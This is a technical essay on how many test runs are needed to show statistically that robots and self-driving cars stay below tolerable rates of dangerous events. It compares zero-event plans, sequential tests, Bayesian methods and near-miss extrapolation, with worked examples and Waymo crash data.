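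The Wilson interval can be even less accurate at the high thresholds that safety requires. Suppose an agent must succeed in 99% of runs, and it fails once in 17. The Wilson interval ends at 98.95%, so the verdict is a fail. Yet an agent that meets the requirement exactly, with a 99% success rate, has at least one failure in 17 runs 16% of the time. *AgentAssay* defines α as the highest acceptable chance of failing a good agent (although its theorem uses α for the chance of passing a bad one), and 16% is about three times an α of 5%. The exact interval extends to 99.85%, which includes the 99% threshold, so the verdict is undecided. The exact interval is safer for rare events and just as quick to compute.

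The paper's experiments do not measure how often an agent passes when its true success rate is too low. They include 5,250 runs in which the software computed the intervals correctly, and the paper takes this as confirmation of the theorem. To measure the rate of mistaken passes, a tester would have to repeat whole campaigns with agents whose true success rate is known to be too low. The later comparison of testing methods included no such agents, since the success rate was 100% for every model and scenario.

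*AgentAssay* also combines the verdicts for several scenarios. The whole set fails if any scenario fails, and it is inconclusive if none fails but at least one is inconclusive. If 20 independent scenarios each have a 5% chance of a false fail, a good agent fails at least one of them 64% of the time, so *AgentAssay* corrects for multiple tests. The chance of false acceptance does not increase with the number of scenarios, because a robot that is too dangerous in one scenario still has to pass that scenario, which it does at most 5% of the time with an exact test.

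### Testing both what happens and how often

A specification can also state the probability of each permitted behaviour. Gerhold and Stoelinga (2015), in *ioco theory for probabilistic automata*, extend conformance testing to such specifications. They give each system two verdicts, and it must pass both. The output verdict is a pass if no run contains an output that the specification forbids. The statistical verdict is a pass if the observed frequencies are close enough to the specified probabilities.

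One example is a music player with a shuffle button, which should choose every song with equal probability. A player that nearly always chooses the same song passes the output verdict, because every song it plays is permitted. A tester can detect the fault only by measuring how often the player chooses each song.

Their numerical example is a fair coin tossed 100 times, with a significance level of 5%. The acceptable range is 40 to 60 heads, which a fair coin produces 96.5% of the time, so a sample with 42 heads is acceptable and one with 38 is not. The next narrower range, 41 to 59, would contain only 94.3% of the results, so it would reject a fair coin more than 5% of the time.

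The two verdicts resemble Myers and Saigol's prescriptive and risk-based rules, since one forbidden output is enough to fail a system, while judging frequencies takes many runs. But Gerhold and Stoelinga's null hypothesis is that the system conforms to its specification, so a statistical pass means only that the runs did not reveal a deviation. With five tosses, their rule would accept a coin with heads on both sides, because a fair coin lands on the same side five times in a row 6.25% of the time, which is too often for the rule to reject the coin.

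Their test is also two-sided, so it rejects deviations in either direction. This is right for a delivery robot that is supposed to choose randomly between two equally long streets so that neither gets all the traffic. But if the specification gave the probability of a near miss as 1%, a robot with none in 1,000 runs would fail. For near misses, the tester should use a one-sided test that fails the robot only for having too many.

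## Calculating how many runs are needed

Suppose the delivery robot makes one test crossing and keeps its distance from everyone. A robot that came too close to someone on 90% of its crossings would still do this one time in ten, so the tester cannot rule out a robot that bad. At 95% confidence, one run without an event rules out only event probabilities above 95%. Ten such runs rule out those above about 26%, and a hundred rule out those above about 3%.

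### Runs without an event

If each run has event probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a robot exactly at the tolerable limit, this chance should be no larger than α, the accepted probability of false acceptance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

and the tester rounds up. For a limit of 1% and an α of 5%, n is −2.996/−0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs.

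For small limits, Gottschalk and colleagues use the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which makes n about −ln(α)/p. The number of runs is about three divided by the limit for an α of 5%, and about 9.2 divided by the limit for an α of 0.01%. Reducing the chance of false acceptance from one in 20 to one in 10,000 requires only about three times as many runs, while a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many.

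The shortcut also works for rates. To show that the robot breaks the half-metre rule less than once per 1,000 hours, the tester needs about 3,000 hours without a breach.

Only valid runs in which the planned situation arose count towards the 299. If one start in ten is invalid or inconclusive, the tester should plan for about 330 starts. If the oracle detects only three quarters of events, a robot at the 1% limit has a recorded event in only 0.75% of its runs, and the requirement rises from 299 runs to 398.

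### Allowing one or two events

A plan that allows no events is the shortest, but a single event is enough to fail it. The tester can instead make more runs and set a higher acceptance number. No simple formula gives n in this case, but a program can increase n until a robot at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. These are the smallest numbers of runs at 95% confidence:

| Tolerable limit | No events allowed | Up to 1 event | Up to 2 events |
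|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

For a robot at the limit, two events in 628 runs is no easier a target than none in 299.

Switching plans partway makes it easier to pass. Suppose the 299-run plan ends with one event, and the manufacturer asks to continue to 473 runs because that plan allows one event. A robot at the 1% limit then has two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%. Sequential methods, which build such extensions into the plan, can keep the total at 5%.

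### How often a good robot fails

All these plans protect pedestrians about equally well, but they treat good robots very differently. With a 1% limit, robots that meet it have the following chances of acceptance:

| Plan | True event probability 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 runs, no events | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 473 runs, up to 1 event | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 628 runs, up to 2 events | 97% | 87% | 39% |
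| 773 runs, up to 3 events | 99% | 93% | 46% |

Under the shortest plan, a robot ten times better than required fails the test about one time in four. The power of a test is the probability that it accepts a system that is good enough. It equals 1 − β, where β is the probability of false rejection.

To choose the number of runs and the acceptance number together, the tester also needs to decide how good a robot has to be before it should usually pass. Suppose a robot with an event probability of 0.2% should pass at least 90% of the time. The tester starts with an acceptance number of zero, finds the smallest n that keeps false acceptance at or below 5%, and calculates the power. If the power is below 90%, the tester raises the acceptance number by one and repeats the calculation. The first plan with enough power has 773 runs and allows three events.

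The manufacturer can estimate the robot's true event probability from earlier drives. An estimate that is too optimistic makes the robot more likely to fail the test but leaves the chance of false acceptance at 5%, so the manufacturer has a good reason to estimate honestly.

A robot only slightly better than the limit needs many more test runs. The tester needs about 1,940 runs and an acceptance number of 12 for a robot with half the tolerable event probability to pass 80% of the time. For some manufacturers, improving the robot will be cheaper than doing that many runs.

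Extra runs help a good robot only if they raise the acceptance number. With 400 runs and a 1% limit, the acceptance number is still zero, and the chance that a robot with an event probability of 0.1% passes falls from 74% to 67%. The extra 101 runs reduce the chance of false acceptance to 1.8%, but a tester who accepts a 5% chance should stop at 299 runs or plan for 473.

### Different numbers for punctuality and danger

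The delivery company in the earlier example accepts one late parcel in 20 but only one dangerous crossing in 100,000. To show that the robot meets these limits, the tester needs 59 runs without a late parcel and 299,572 runs without a dangerous crossing. If each run takes 20 minutes, including the return to the depot, one robot driving continuously would need about 20 hours for the first set of runs and just over 11 years for the second. The company can test punctuality on the street, but it will need a simulator, other evidence or both to test for dangerous crossings.

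A plan that allows no events also makes little sense for late parcels, which are only a nuisance and which the company expects. A robot that is late 2% of the time would pass the 59-run plan only 30% of the time. If the plan instead used 234 runs and allowed up to six late parcels, the robot would pass about 81% of the time. The company may also accept a larger α for punctuality, since a wrong decision would do little harm. If α is 20%, 32 runs without a late parcel are enough.

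The same runs can count towards both judgements, but each judgement needs a different number of runs. If the robot completes those 234 runs without a dangerous crossing, the tester still can't exclude a true rate of one dangerous crossing in 80 runs. "Passed 234 runs" in a test report could therefore describe a robot that arrives on time but hasn't been shown to be safe.

### Fifty scenarios

Performing 50 test cases once each takes 50 runs. If each test case has its own 1% limit and allows no events, the total rises to 14,950.

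This also makes it almost impossible for a good robot to pass. A robot with an event probability of 0.1% in every scenario passes each plan 74% of the time, but it passes all 50 only about once in three million attempts. The rule allows no events in the 14,950 runs, and this robot would average about 15.

The first remedy is to let the robot pass a scenario despite a few events. With 628 runs per scenario and up to two events allowed in each scenario, the robot's chance of passing every scenario rises to 27%. The tester can raise this further by limiting how often a good robot is rejected. For a good robot to pass the whole set at least 90% of the time, it must pass each scenario about 99.8% of the time. A plan with 1,049 runs per scenario and up to five events achieves this, but it requires 52,450 runs in total.

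The second remedy is to pool the scenarios by exposure. The tester sets one limit for all of them together and draws runs in proportion to how often each situation occurs in real use. A single set of 628 runs with up to two events is then enough, but it shows only that the average event probability is below 1%. If meeting children outside a school makes up 0.5% of the robot's encounters, the robot could come too close to them every time and still meet the pooled limit. The tester would see that situation only about three times in 628 runs.

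A separate, looser ceiling for each scenario would catch such a robot. For example, if at most one event occurs in 46 runs of a scenario, the tester can show that the event probability in that scenario is below 10%.

| Plan | Total runs | Chance that the 0.1% robot passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 299 runs per scenario, no events | 14,950 | about 1 in 3 million |
| 628 runs per scenario, up to 2 events in each | 31,400 | 27% |
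| 1,049 runs per scenario, up to 5 events in each | 52,450 | 96% |
| 628 pooled runs, up to 2 events in total | 628 | 97% |
| 628 pooled runs, plus 46 per scenario with up to 1 event in each | 2,928 | 93% |

The last plan is a reasonable compromise if the authority cares mainly about the total risk to pedestrians. It needs fewer runs than the first three because it proves less. If the authority insists on 1% in every scenario, pooling the runs cannot show that the system meets it.

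If the company may release the robot in only the scenarios it passed, the test plan must separately control the chance of false acceptance across all scenarios. Suppose the robot is exactly at the limit in 20 of the 50 scenarios. It has a 5% chance of passing each of the 20, so there is a 64% chance that the company releases it in at least one of them. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. Gottschalk and colleagues use it when several components of a perception system must each meet a limit. Here it reduces α from 5% to 0.1% for each scenario, which increases the zero-event plan from 299 to 688 runs.

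### A unit test that calculates its own repetitions

Programmers have a similar problem when they test code that makes random choices. *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) describes an extension for the Python testing tool PyTest. The programmer writes an ordinary unit test, which checks one property of a small piece of code, and also states a violation probability p and an error probability ε. ProbTest calculates the number of repetitions k, then runs the test up to k times, stopping at the first violation.

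The calculation comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every kind of coupon at least once. Here there are two kinds of outcome, since the property either holds or fails. The chance of not having seen both after k runs is

(1 − p)ᵏ + pᵏ

When p is small, the second term is negligible, which leaves the zero-event formula with ε in place of α. ProbTest therefore makes 299 runs when p is 1% and ε is 5%, or 390 if ε is 2%.

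Christensen and colleagues tried ProbTest on a skip list, a data structure that places shortcuts using simulated coin tosses. They planted eight bugs, some of which appeared only in rare arrangements, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times for each bug. ProbTest found each bug in at least 95.5% of the repetitions. They also tested programs that had learned to move through simple simulated worlds. One program, which had to cross a slippery frozen lake, exceeded its limit of 100 steps in about 0.2% of runs. With p set to 0.1%, ProbTest made up to 2,995 runs per attempt and found a violation in 99% of attempts.

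According to the paper, if all k runs pass, "the property holds with probability" 1 − ε. That claim is too strong, because ε measures how often a bad program would pass, not what share of passing programs are bad. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate, and a team tests only programs that fail at exactly that rate. About 5% of them will pass 299 runs, and all of those will still fail in 1% of runs.

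The paper also presents a violation as proof that the property does not hold. This is right for a skip list, because a correct skip list never loses an entry. But if the requirement allows violations in up to 1% of runs, a program with violations in 0.5% of runs meets the requirement and still fails ProbTest 78% of the time. For the delivery robot, ProbTest's rule would have the same high false-rejection rate as any other zero-event plan.

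ProbTest also saves fewer runs compared with other methods than claimed. The paper compares it with a method that estimates the violation probability to within one percentage point, and reports that this method needs over 70,000 runs. By the paper's own formula, it needs only about 18,400. Estimating a probability is also a different task from checking it against a limit.

### Counting crashes by the mile

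Engineers use the same calculation for self-driving cars on public roads, with miles instead of runs. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, used data on human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who had one crash per 15,414 miles. Assuming one of two drivers is mainly responsible for each crash, they estimated that a human driver causes one crash per 30,829 miles. Driverless cars would have to cover about three times that distance, 92,355 miles, without causing a crash to show they are at least as good. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, which are rarer, the distance is about 510,000 miles.

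They then read the reports of 21 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars and judged the car to be at fault in five. The reports often omitted details such as speed, so they could not tell whether none, one or two of the five carried a meaningful risk of injury. By their formula, the distance needed to match human drivers would be about 509,000 miles if none did, 807,000 if one did and 1.07 million if two did. The cars had driven 1.24 million miles, which is enough in all three cases. But if they had judged that a third crash carried this risk, the requirement would have risen to 1.32 million miles and the result would have been undecided.

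Deaths are far rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also considered cars with a death rate 20% below the human one. After 5 billion miles, such cars would have only a 50% chance of showing that they are better than humans. For an 80% chance, they give 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. This figure is slightly too low, because their approximation uses the cars' own death rate to calculate how much chance variation to expect at the human rate. Correcting this gives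 about 13 billion miles.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Fleets have grown much faster than these examples assumed. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but the record is not free of deaths. An Arizona news report, *Data* (2026), describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. This death counts because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of who caused them.

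With one death, the distance needed for the same limit rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and with two, to about 578 million. One death in 271.3 million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. More deaths may also be added to the count. CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane. Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's mileage figure, so a tester would have to decide in advance which areas to include.

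Even so, the answer may not require billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock's highest figures apply to cars only slightly better than human drivers. A fleet with one fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo added 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027.

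The existing mileage is more than enough to compare injury rates. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. Human drivers would have had about 58 of these more serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large, although the comparison depends on how Waymo calculated the human rates.

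An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, supports this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But Clubic notes that in Austin the study found 4% more crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. The pooled figure hides this, just as a pooled test of the delivery robot can hide what happens outside one school.

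Waymo's total also pools all its software versions. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match human drivers. He based this on 50,000 paid rides a week, which the company has long outgrown. But his calculation also assumes, as he noted, that software updates never introduce a new defect, and growth does not remove that problem. If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 23 million miles at the current pace. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 87 crashes with an injury and, at the national rate, cause only a quarter of a death. A version that was much worse than its predecessors would therefore show up in the injury figures but might not show up in the death figures.

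## Reducing the number of runs

The easiest way to shorten a campaign is to accept a higher chance of passing an unsafe system. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that an example in ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that can be dangerous even when nothing in them is broken, uses 67% confidence. At that level, a 1% limit requires 111 runs without an event instead of 299, but a robot exactly at the limit passes about one time in three.

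Other methods are meant to save runs without lowering the required confidence. Each has a drawback, usually an assumption that the fixed plans do not need.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A fixed plan of 628 runs continues to the end even if the robot has done well from the start. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, checks after every run whether the evidence is already strong enough. The tester first chooses two event probabilities to compare, here 1% (the tolerable limit) and 0.1% (a robot that should pass). After n runs with k events, the likelihood ratio is

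R = (0.01/0.001)ᵏ × (0.99/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The ratio R is how many times more probable the results are for the bad robot than for the good one. Each event multiplies R by 10, and each run without an event multiplies it by about 0.991. With both error probabilities at 5%, the tester accepts the robot when R falls to 1/19, stops without accepting it when R reaches 19 (0.95/0.05), and otherwise continues testing.

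Any series of runs that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as probable for the good robot as for the bad one. The bad robot's chance of acceptance is therefore at most 1/19 of the good robot's, and so at most 5.3%. If no events occur, R reaches 1/19 after ln(19)/0.00905 runs, which rounds up to 326. Each event delays acceptance by about 255 runs.

| Events so far | Accept at run | Stop without accepting if the latest event came by run |
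|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | – |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |

By exact calculation, a tester following these rules accepts the bad robot 5.1% of the time and rejects the good one 2.3% of the time. A tester who needs a strict 5% limit on false acceptance can wait until R falls to 1/20, which takes 332 clean runs.

The exact average length of the sequential test is about 415 runs for the good robot and 250 for the bad one. Wald's approximation gives only about 390 and 190 because it assumes that R stops almost exactly at a boundary, whereas a single event multiplies R by 10 and usually carries it well past 19. The fixed plan takes 628 runs for the good robot and about 290 on average for the bad one, where it can stop at the third event. The sequential test therefore saves more runs when the robot is good.

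A robot whose event probability lies between the two probabilities takes the longest to test. At an event probability of 0.4%, a campaign averages about 530 runs, and some exceed 1,000. The tester should set a maximum number of runs in advance and call the campaign undecided if it reaches that maximum without a verdict.

Betschinske and colleagues warn that the test protects the public only if both probabilities are at least as strict as the tolerable limit. They criticise a 2024 method for driver-assistance systems that compares a barely acceptable system with a worse one, because a system somewhat worse than the limit can then pass too often.

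They also point out that the sequential test rarely beats the shortest possible campaign. They calculate that, with a 1% chance of false acceptance, it does so only if it rejects good systems about 92% of the time. That figure assumes that the tester makes no decision until an event occurs. Here the tester can also accept during a stretch without events, so the delivery robot's minimum drops below 299 runs once the test rejects the good robot about 26% of the time. But the 299-run plan also rejects that robot 26% of the time, so the sequential test shortens the average campaign but not the minimum.

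The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that the event probability stays the same. If engineers change the software after run 200, the first 200 runs tested a different version of the robot. The tester must also fix the boundaries beforehand, because the guarantee does not cover an unplanned extension.

### Counting earlier evidence

If the robot completed 200 clean runs before the campaign, Bayesian statistics can include them. The tester uses them to set a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the event probability is before the campaign, and then updates that distribution with the campaign's results.

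A uniform prior treats every event probability from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean runs, the probability that the event probability exceeds 1% is 0.99ⁿ⁺¹, so the tester needs 298 runs for 95% confidence, one fewer than before. If the prior also includes evidence equivalent to 200 clean runs, the exponent becomes n + 201 and 98 new clean runs are enough. If one event occurs in the new runs, the tester needs 272 new runs in total.

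The saving is justified only if the earlier runs are as informative about the present robot as new ones would be. Betschinske and colleagues caution that even small changes to a system can change its behaviour considerably, and that there is no standard method for turning expert knowledge or data from older systems into a prior. If the tester judges that old runs are worth half as much as new ones, the test requires 198 new runs, and the new data cannot confirm that one half was the right discount.

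A prior can reduce the number of runs required even without earlier evidence. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often use when they know little, gives more weight to values near zero than the uniform prior does. It reduces the requirement from 298 runs to about 190. Because this reduction doesn't come from knowing more about the robot, Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior unless there is an accepted way to justify another.

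Bayesian updating is also useful for planning tests. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, calculate how many tests a manufacturer should run each quarter, given the results so far. Their method weighs the benefit of demonstrating safety against a penalty for each dangerous event during testing. It assumes that testing covers all operating conditions evenly.

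### Conservative Bayesian inference

To specify a full prior distribution, the tester must say how plausible every possible event probability is, and hardly anyone can justify those choices. They strongly affect the answer when there are few or no events. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) ask the tester for only three things: an engineering goal, the confidence that the system already meets it, and the lowest event probability that is physically achievable. Many priors fit these statements, and conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the system after the test.

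Suppose the delivery robot's goal is 0.1% and the tolerable limit is 1%. If there are no events, the worst prior puts all the probability on two values. The robot either only just meets its goal or is only just above the limit. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, the confidence after n clean runs is

θ × 0.999ⁿ / [θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ]

| Prior confidence that the robot meets the 0.1% goal | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in the 1% limit |
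|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The number of runs, 326, is the same as in Wald's test because the odds start even and the data again have to favour the good robot by 19 to 1. The last row shows that the prior alone can determine the result. No amount of testing can support a limit stricter than the goal, because the assessor has not said how likely the robot is to meet such a limit.

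*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to Kalra and Paddock's limit for self-driving cars, the US death rate per mile. The goal is a rate 100 times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

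The 90% figure needs evidence to support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor can then ask how many similar systems that passed the same checks turned out to be as good as intended. A new kind of robot may have no such record, in which case the 90% would be little more than the manufacturer's opinion.

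The method also requires many more runs after an event. If the lowest achievable event probability for the delivery robot is one in a million, a single event raises the requirement from 83 runs to 992. The worst prior is then one under which a good robot almost never has an event, so a single event is strong evidence that the robot is not good.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that gets new software after completing its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the original version did. This is because their calculation does not carry over the 90% confidence in the goal, only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

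### The objection that miles differ

All these calculations treat the vehicle as a black box with the same event probability for every mile. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects that a mile on a motorway and a mile in city traffic provide different evidence. He proposes using a separate accident probability for each driving condition and estimating how often each condition occurs.

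One of his invented examples has five driving conditions. The worst has an expected accident probability of 0.66% per mile and an expected 10% share of driving. A fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst condition. The estimated accident probability falls in every condition, to 0.47% in the worst. But the model also uses the miles driven in each condition to update its expected share of driving, and the worst condition's share rises to 23%. The average accident probability per mile therefore rises from 0.23% to 0.25%.

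Whether this result holds depends on who chose the routes. If customers chose them, the cars will spend more time in difficult conditions than expected, which a black-box model does not capture. If a test team chose them, the routes are not evidence of future use. With the original shares, the average falls to 0.20%.

Popov also finds that conservative Bayesian inference can be too optimistic, though one of his figures is wrong. For a limit of 0.3%, he reports 92.6% confidence from the conservative method after the clean miles, compared with 91.2% from an ordinary black-box calculation with the full prior. The conservative figure cannot be the higher one, because the method takes the lowest confidence that any matching prior gives. His calculation applies the 82% prior confidence in the 0.3% limit to the stricter goal of 0.1%. Corrected, the conservative result stays at 82%. This is still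 higher than the 76% from his model with separate conditions, so his main objection holds.

His own model assumes that an accident in one condition doesn't change the estimated risk in the others, which he acknowledges is hard to justify. One camera fault could cause accidents both in rain and at dusk. For the delivery robot, the lesson is to record the conditions of every run, since nobody can recover them from a total.

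### Testing where the danger is

Suppose all of the delivery robot's unacceptable-risk events are confined to 2% of its encounters, such as crossings with a vehicle approaching, and the tolerable limit is one event in 10,000 encounters overall. The limit within that 2% is then 0.0001/0.02, or one in 200. A tester who tests only those encounters needs 598 runs without such an event instead of 29,956.

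An event probability of one in 9,800 in the other 98% would by itself reach the limit, and ruling this out by testing would take about 29,000 clean runs, which would cancel the reduction in runs. The tester therefore needs a different kind of argument, such as that the robot is parked in its depot or that a mechanical limiter keeps it too slow to hurt anyone. Betschinske and colleagues likewise regard it as safe to leave out conditions in which the system is guaranteed to be inactive. They are more sceptical about choosing routes on which failures have been common, because the route may not have caused the failures.

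The 2% figure also needs evidence. If the dangerous situations make up 4% of encounters instead, the same 598 runs show only that the overall event probability is below one in 5,000.

When events can occur in any situation, the tester can still run more of the dangerous situations and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Each run's weight is its situation's share of real use divided by that situation's share of the test runs. Suppose dangerous situations make up 2% of real use but half of 1,000 test runs. A dangerous run then has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and an ordinary run has a weight of 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. If five events occur, all in dangerous runs, the estimated event probability is 5 × 0.04/1,000, or 0.02%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.5%, which is 25 times too high.

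One more event in an ordinary run would raise the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. A few heavily weighted runs can therefore dominate the result, and the usual acceptance numbers do not apply because events do not all count equally. Describing a situation by many features makes this dominance worse. If ten independent features are each half as common in the test as in real use, a run that has all ten gets a weight of 1,024. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that used such weights to justify a shorter distance, although simulation studies often use them.

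Stratification is a simpler method in which the tester divides operation into classes, tests each one separately and weights the results by how common each class is. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) estimate the failure probability in a class as 1/(2 + t) after t tests without a failure. They then allocate tests to minimize total risk, taking severity into account.

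Suppose the delivery robot completes 1,000 clean runs, and the dangerous and ordinary situations are equally severe. If the tester divides the runs in proportion to real use (20 dangerous and 980 ordinary), the estimated event probability is 0.19%. With the best division (123 dangerous and 877 ordinary), it is 0.13%. The dangerous class gets more runs than its share of real use because the first few runs in a class reduce the uncertainty most.

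Haensel and colleagues also update the class frequencies after release, using data from all deployed vehicles. If the robot moves to a town where dangerous situations make up 10% of encounters, the estimate rises to 0.18%. About 250 more clean runs, three quarters of them in dangerous situations, bring it back to 0.13%. These are average estimates, not upper limits at 95% confidence, so they are more useful for deciding what to test next than for deciding whether to accept the robot.

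### Measuring the steps that lead to an event

Serious injuries are rare partly because several things have to go wrong in a row. ISO 21448 allows engineers to calculate backwards from a limit on harm to a limit on the behaviour that causes it. Suppose the authority tolerates one serious injury per million hours from needless emergency stops on the pavement. Somebody is close behind the robot in 10% of these stops, cannot avoid it in 20% of those cases, and is seriously injured in 5% of the resulting collisions. Only one stop in 1,000 then causes a serious injury, so the robot may make one needless stop per 1,000 hours. Showing this takes about 3,000 hours without a needless stop, instead of 3 million hours without a serious injury. But if the 5% estimate is wrong and 10% of collisions cause serious injuries, a robot that stops at the permitted rate will seriously injure twice as many people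 as the authority tolerates.

The behaviour itself can also have stages. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, proposed analysing a car's perception and its surroundings separately and combining the results into a claim about the whole vehicle. ISO 21448 has since adopted the method. Betschinske and colleagues explain how it applies to automatic emergency braking, where the dangerous behaviour is braking for no reason. This starts with a false collision prediction, but only some false predictions lead to braking. The rate of needless braking is therefore

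rate of false predictions × probability that a false prediction leads to braking

Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to stop needlessly in the middle of the road on at most one crossing in 10,000, and only a false obstacle detection can cause such a stop. The tester splits the 5% error equally between two steps.

1. Feed 736 recorded false detections into the robot's current software. If none of them leads to a stop, the probability of stopping after a false detection is below 0.5%.
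2. Calculate the new limit for false detections, which is 0.0001/0.005, or 2% of crossings. Make 1,000 crossings and accept the robot if at most 11 have a false detection.

A robot with false detections on 0.5% of crossings passes the second step more than 99% of the time. The tester needs 1,000 crossings and 736 replays instead of 29,956 clean crossings.

At a rate of 0.5%, the robot would have to make about 147,000 crossings to produce the 736 recordings of false detections, almost five times as many crossings as the direct test requires. Betschinske and colleagues consider using recordings from older systems, but the tester would then have to show that the new robot makes the same kinds of false detection, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to do this. For example, a new camera might remove the harmless errors caused by shadows but leave the ones that make the robot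 stop.

Someone also has to decide which detections were false. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) points out that human labelling is subjective and becomes impractical for collision predictions, which are far more frequent than actual braking. It proposes objective classification rules instead, but still describes road testing as indispensable for finding unknown causes.

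Redundant parts can reduce the number of runs in a similar way. If a collision requires two independent sensors to miss the same pedestrian, and each misses at most one pedestrian in 100, both will miss at most one in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 368 tests of each sensor without a miss, if the 5% chance of error is divided equally between them. But if low sun blinds both sensors together in one encounter out of 1,000, they will both miss at least ten times as many pedestrians as that limit allows, and testing the sensors separately cannot reveal this.

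### Whether near misses predict serious harm

Near misses are the most tempting substitute for serious events because they are much more common. In extreme value analysis, which Liu and colleagues applied to junctions in Leeds, the tester chooses a measure of how close each near miss came to a collision, fits a curve to the most extreme values, and extends the curve to the point of collision.

Suppose that in 10,000 crossings the robot passes within 0.5 metres of somebody 100 times, within 0.4 metres 32 times and within 0.3 metres 10 times. The count falls by a factor of about 3.2 for every 10 centimetres. If this trend continues down to a distance of zero, the robot will touch somebody on about one crossing in 32,000. Without this extrapolation, 10,000 crossings without contact show only that the probability of contact is below about one in 3,300.

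However, if the true factor is 2.7, the expected counts are 100, 37 and 14, and the observed counts could easily differ from these by chance. With this factor, the estimate becomes one contact in 14,000 crossings, more than twice as many.

Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues applied the method to ordinary driving on real roads and obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from much less driving than a hypothesis test needs. Betschinske and colleagues consider research on precursors especially important because it also reveals how a system fails. But Åsljung and colleagues' results depended heavily on their measure of closeness, and there are no agreed criteria for choosing one.

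The disagreement is largely about whether near misses and serious accidents have the same causes. If the robot sometimes brakes a little late, a close pass and a collision differ only in degree, so it makes sense to use the curve to predict collisions. But the curve contains no information about collisions with people the robot fails to detect at all. Even a curve that predicted collisions well for human drivers might fail for the robot, because drivers and cameras miss different things.

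A tester can check part of this by comparing the causes of the closest near misses with the causes of known collisions, including simulated ones. If the causes differ, engineers can still use the near misses to decide what to repair, but near misses should not replace serious events in the pass criterion.

### When each method fails

| Method | Saving in the examples | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
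| Sequential test | about 415 runs on average for a good robot instead of 628 | The robot changes during the campaign, or the tester compares the wrong two probabilities |
| Earlier runs as a prior | 98 new runs instead of 299 | The earlier robot or its surroundings were different |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 83 runs instead of 299 | Nobody can justify the 90% prior confidence; a single event also removes the saving |
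| Dangerous situations only | 598 runs instead of 29,956 | Events also occur elsewhere, or the dangerous situations are more common than assumed |
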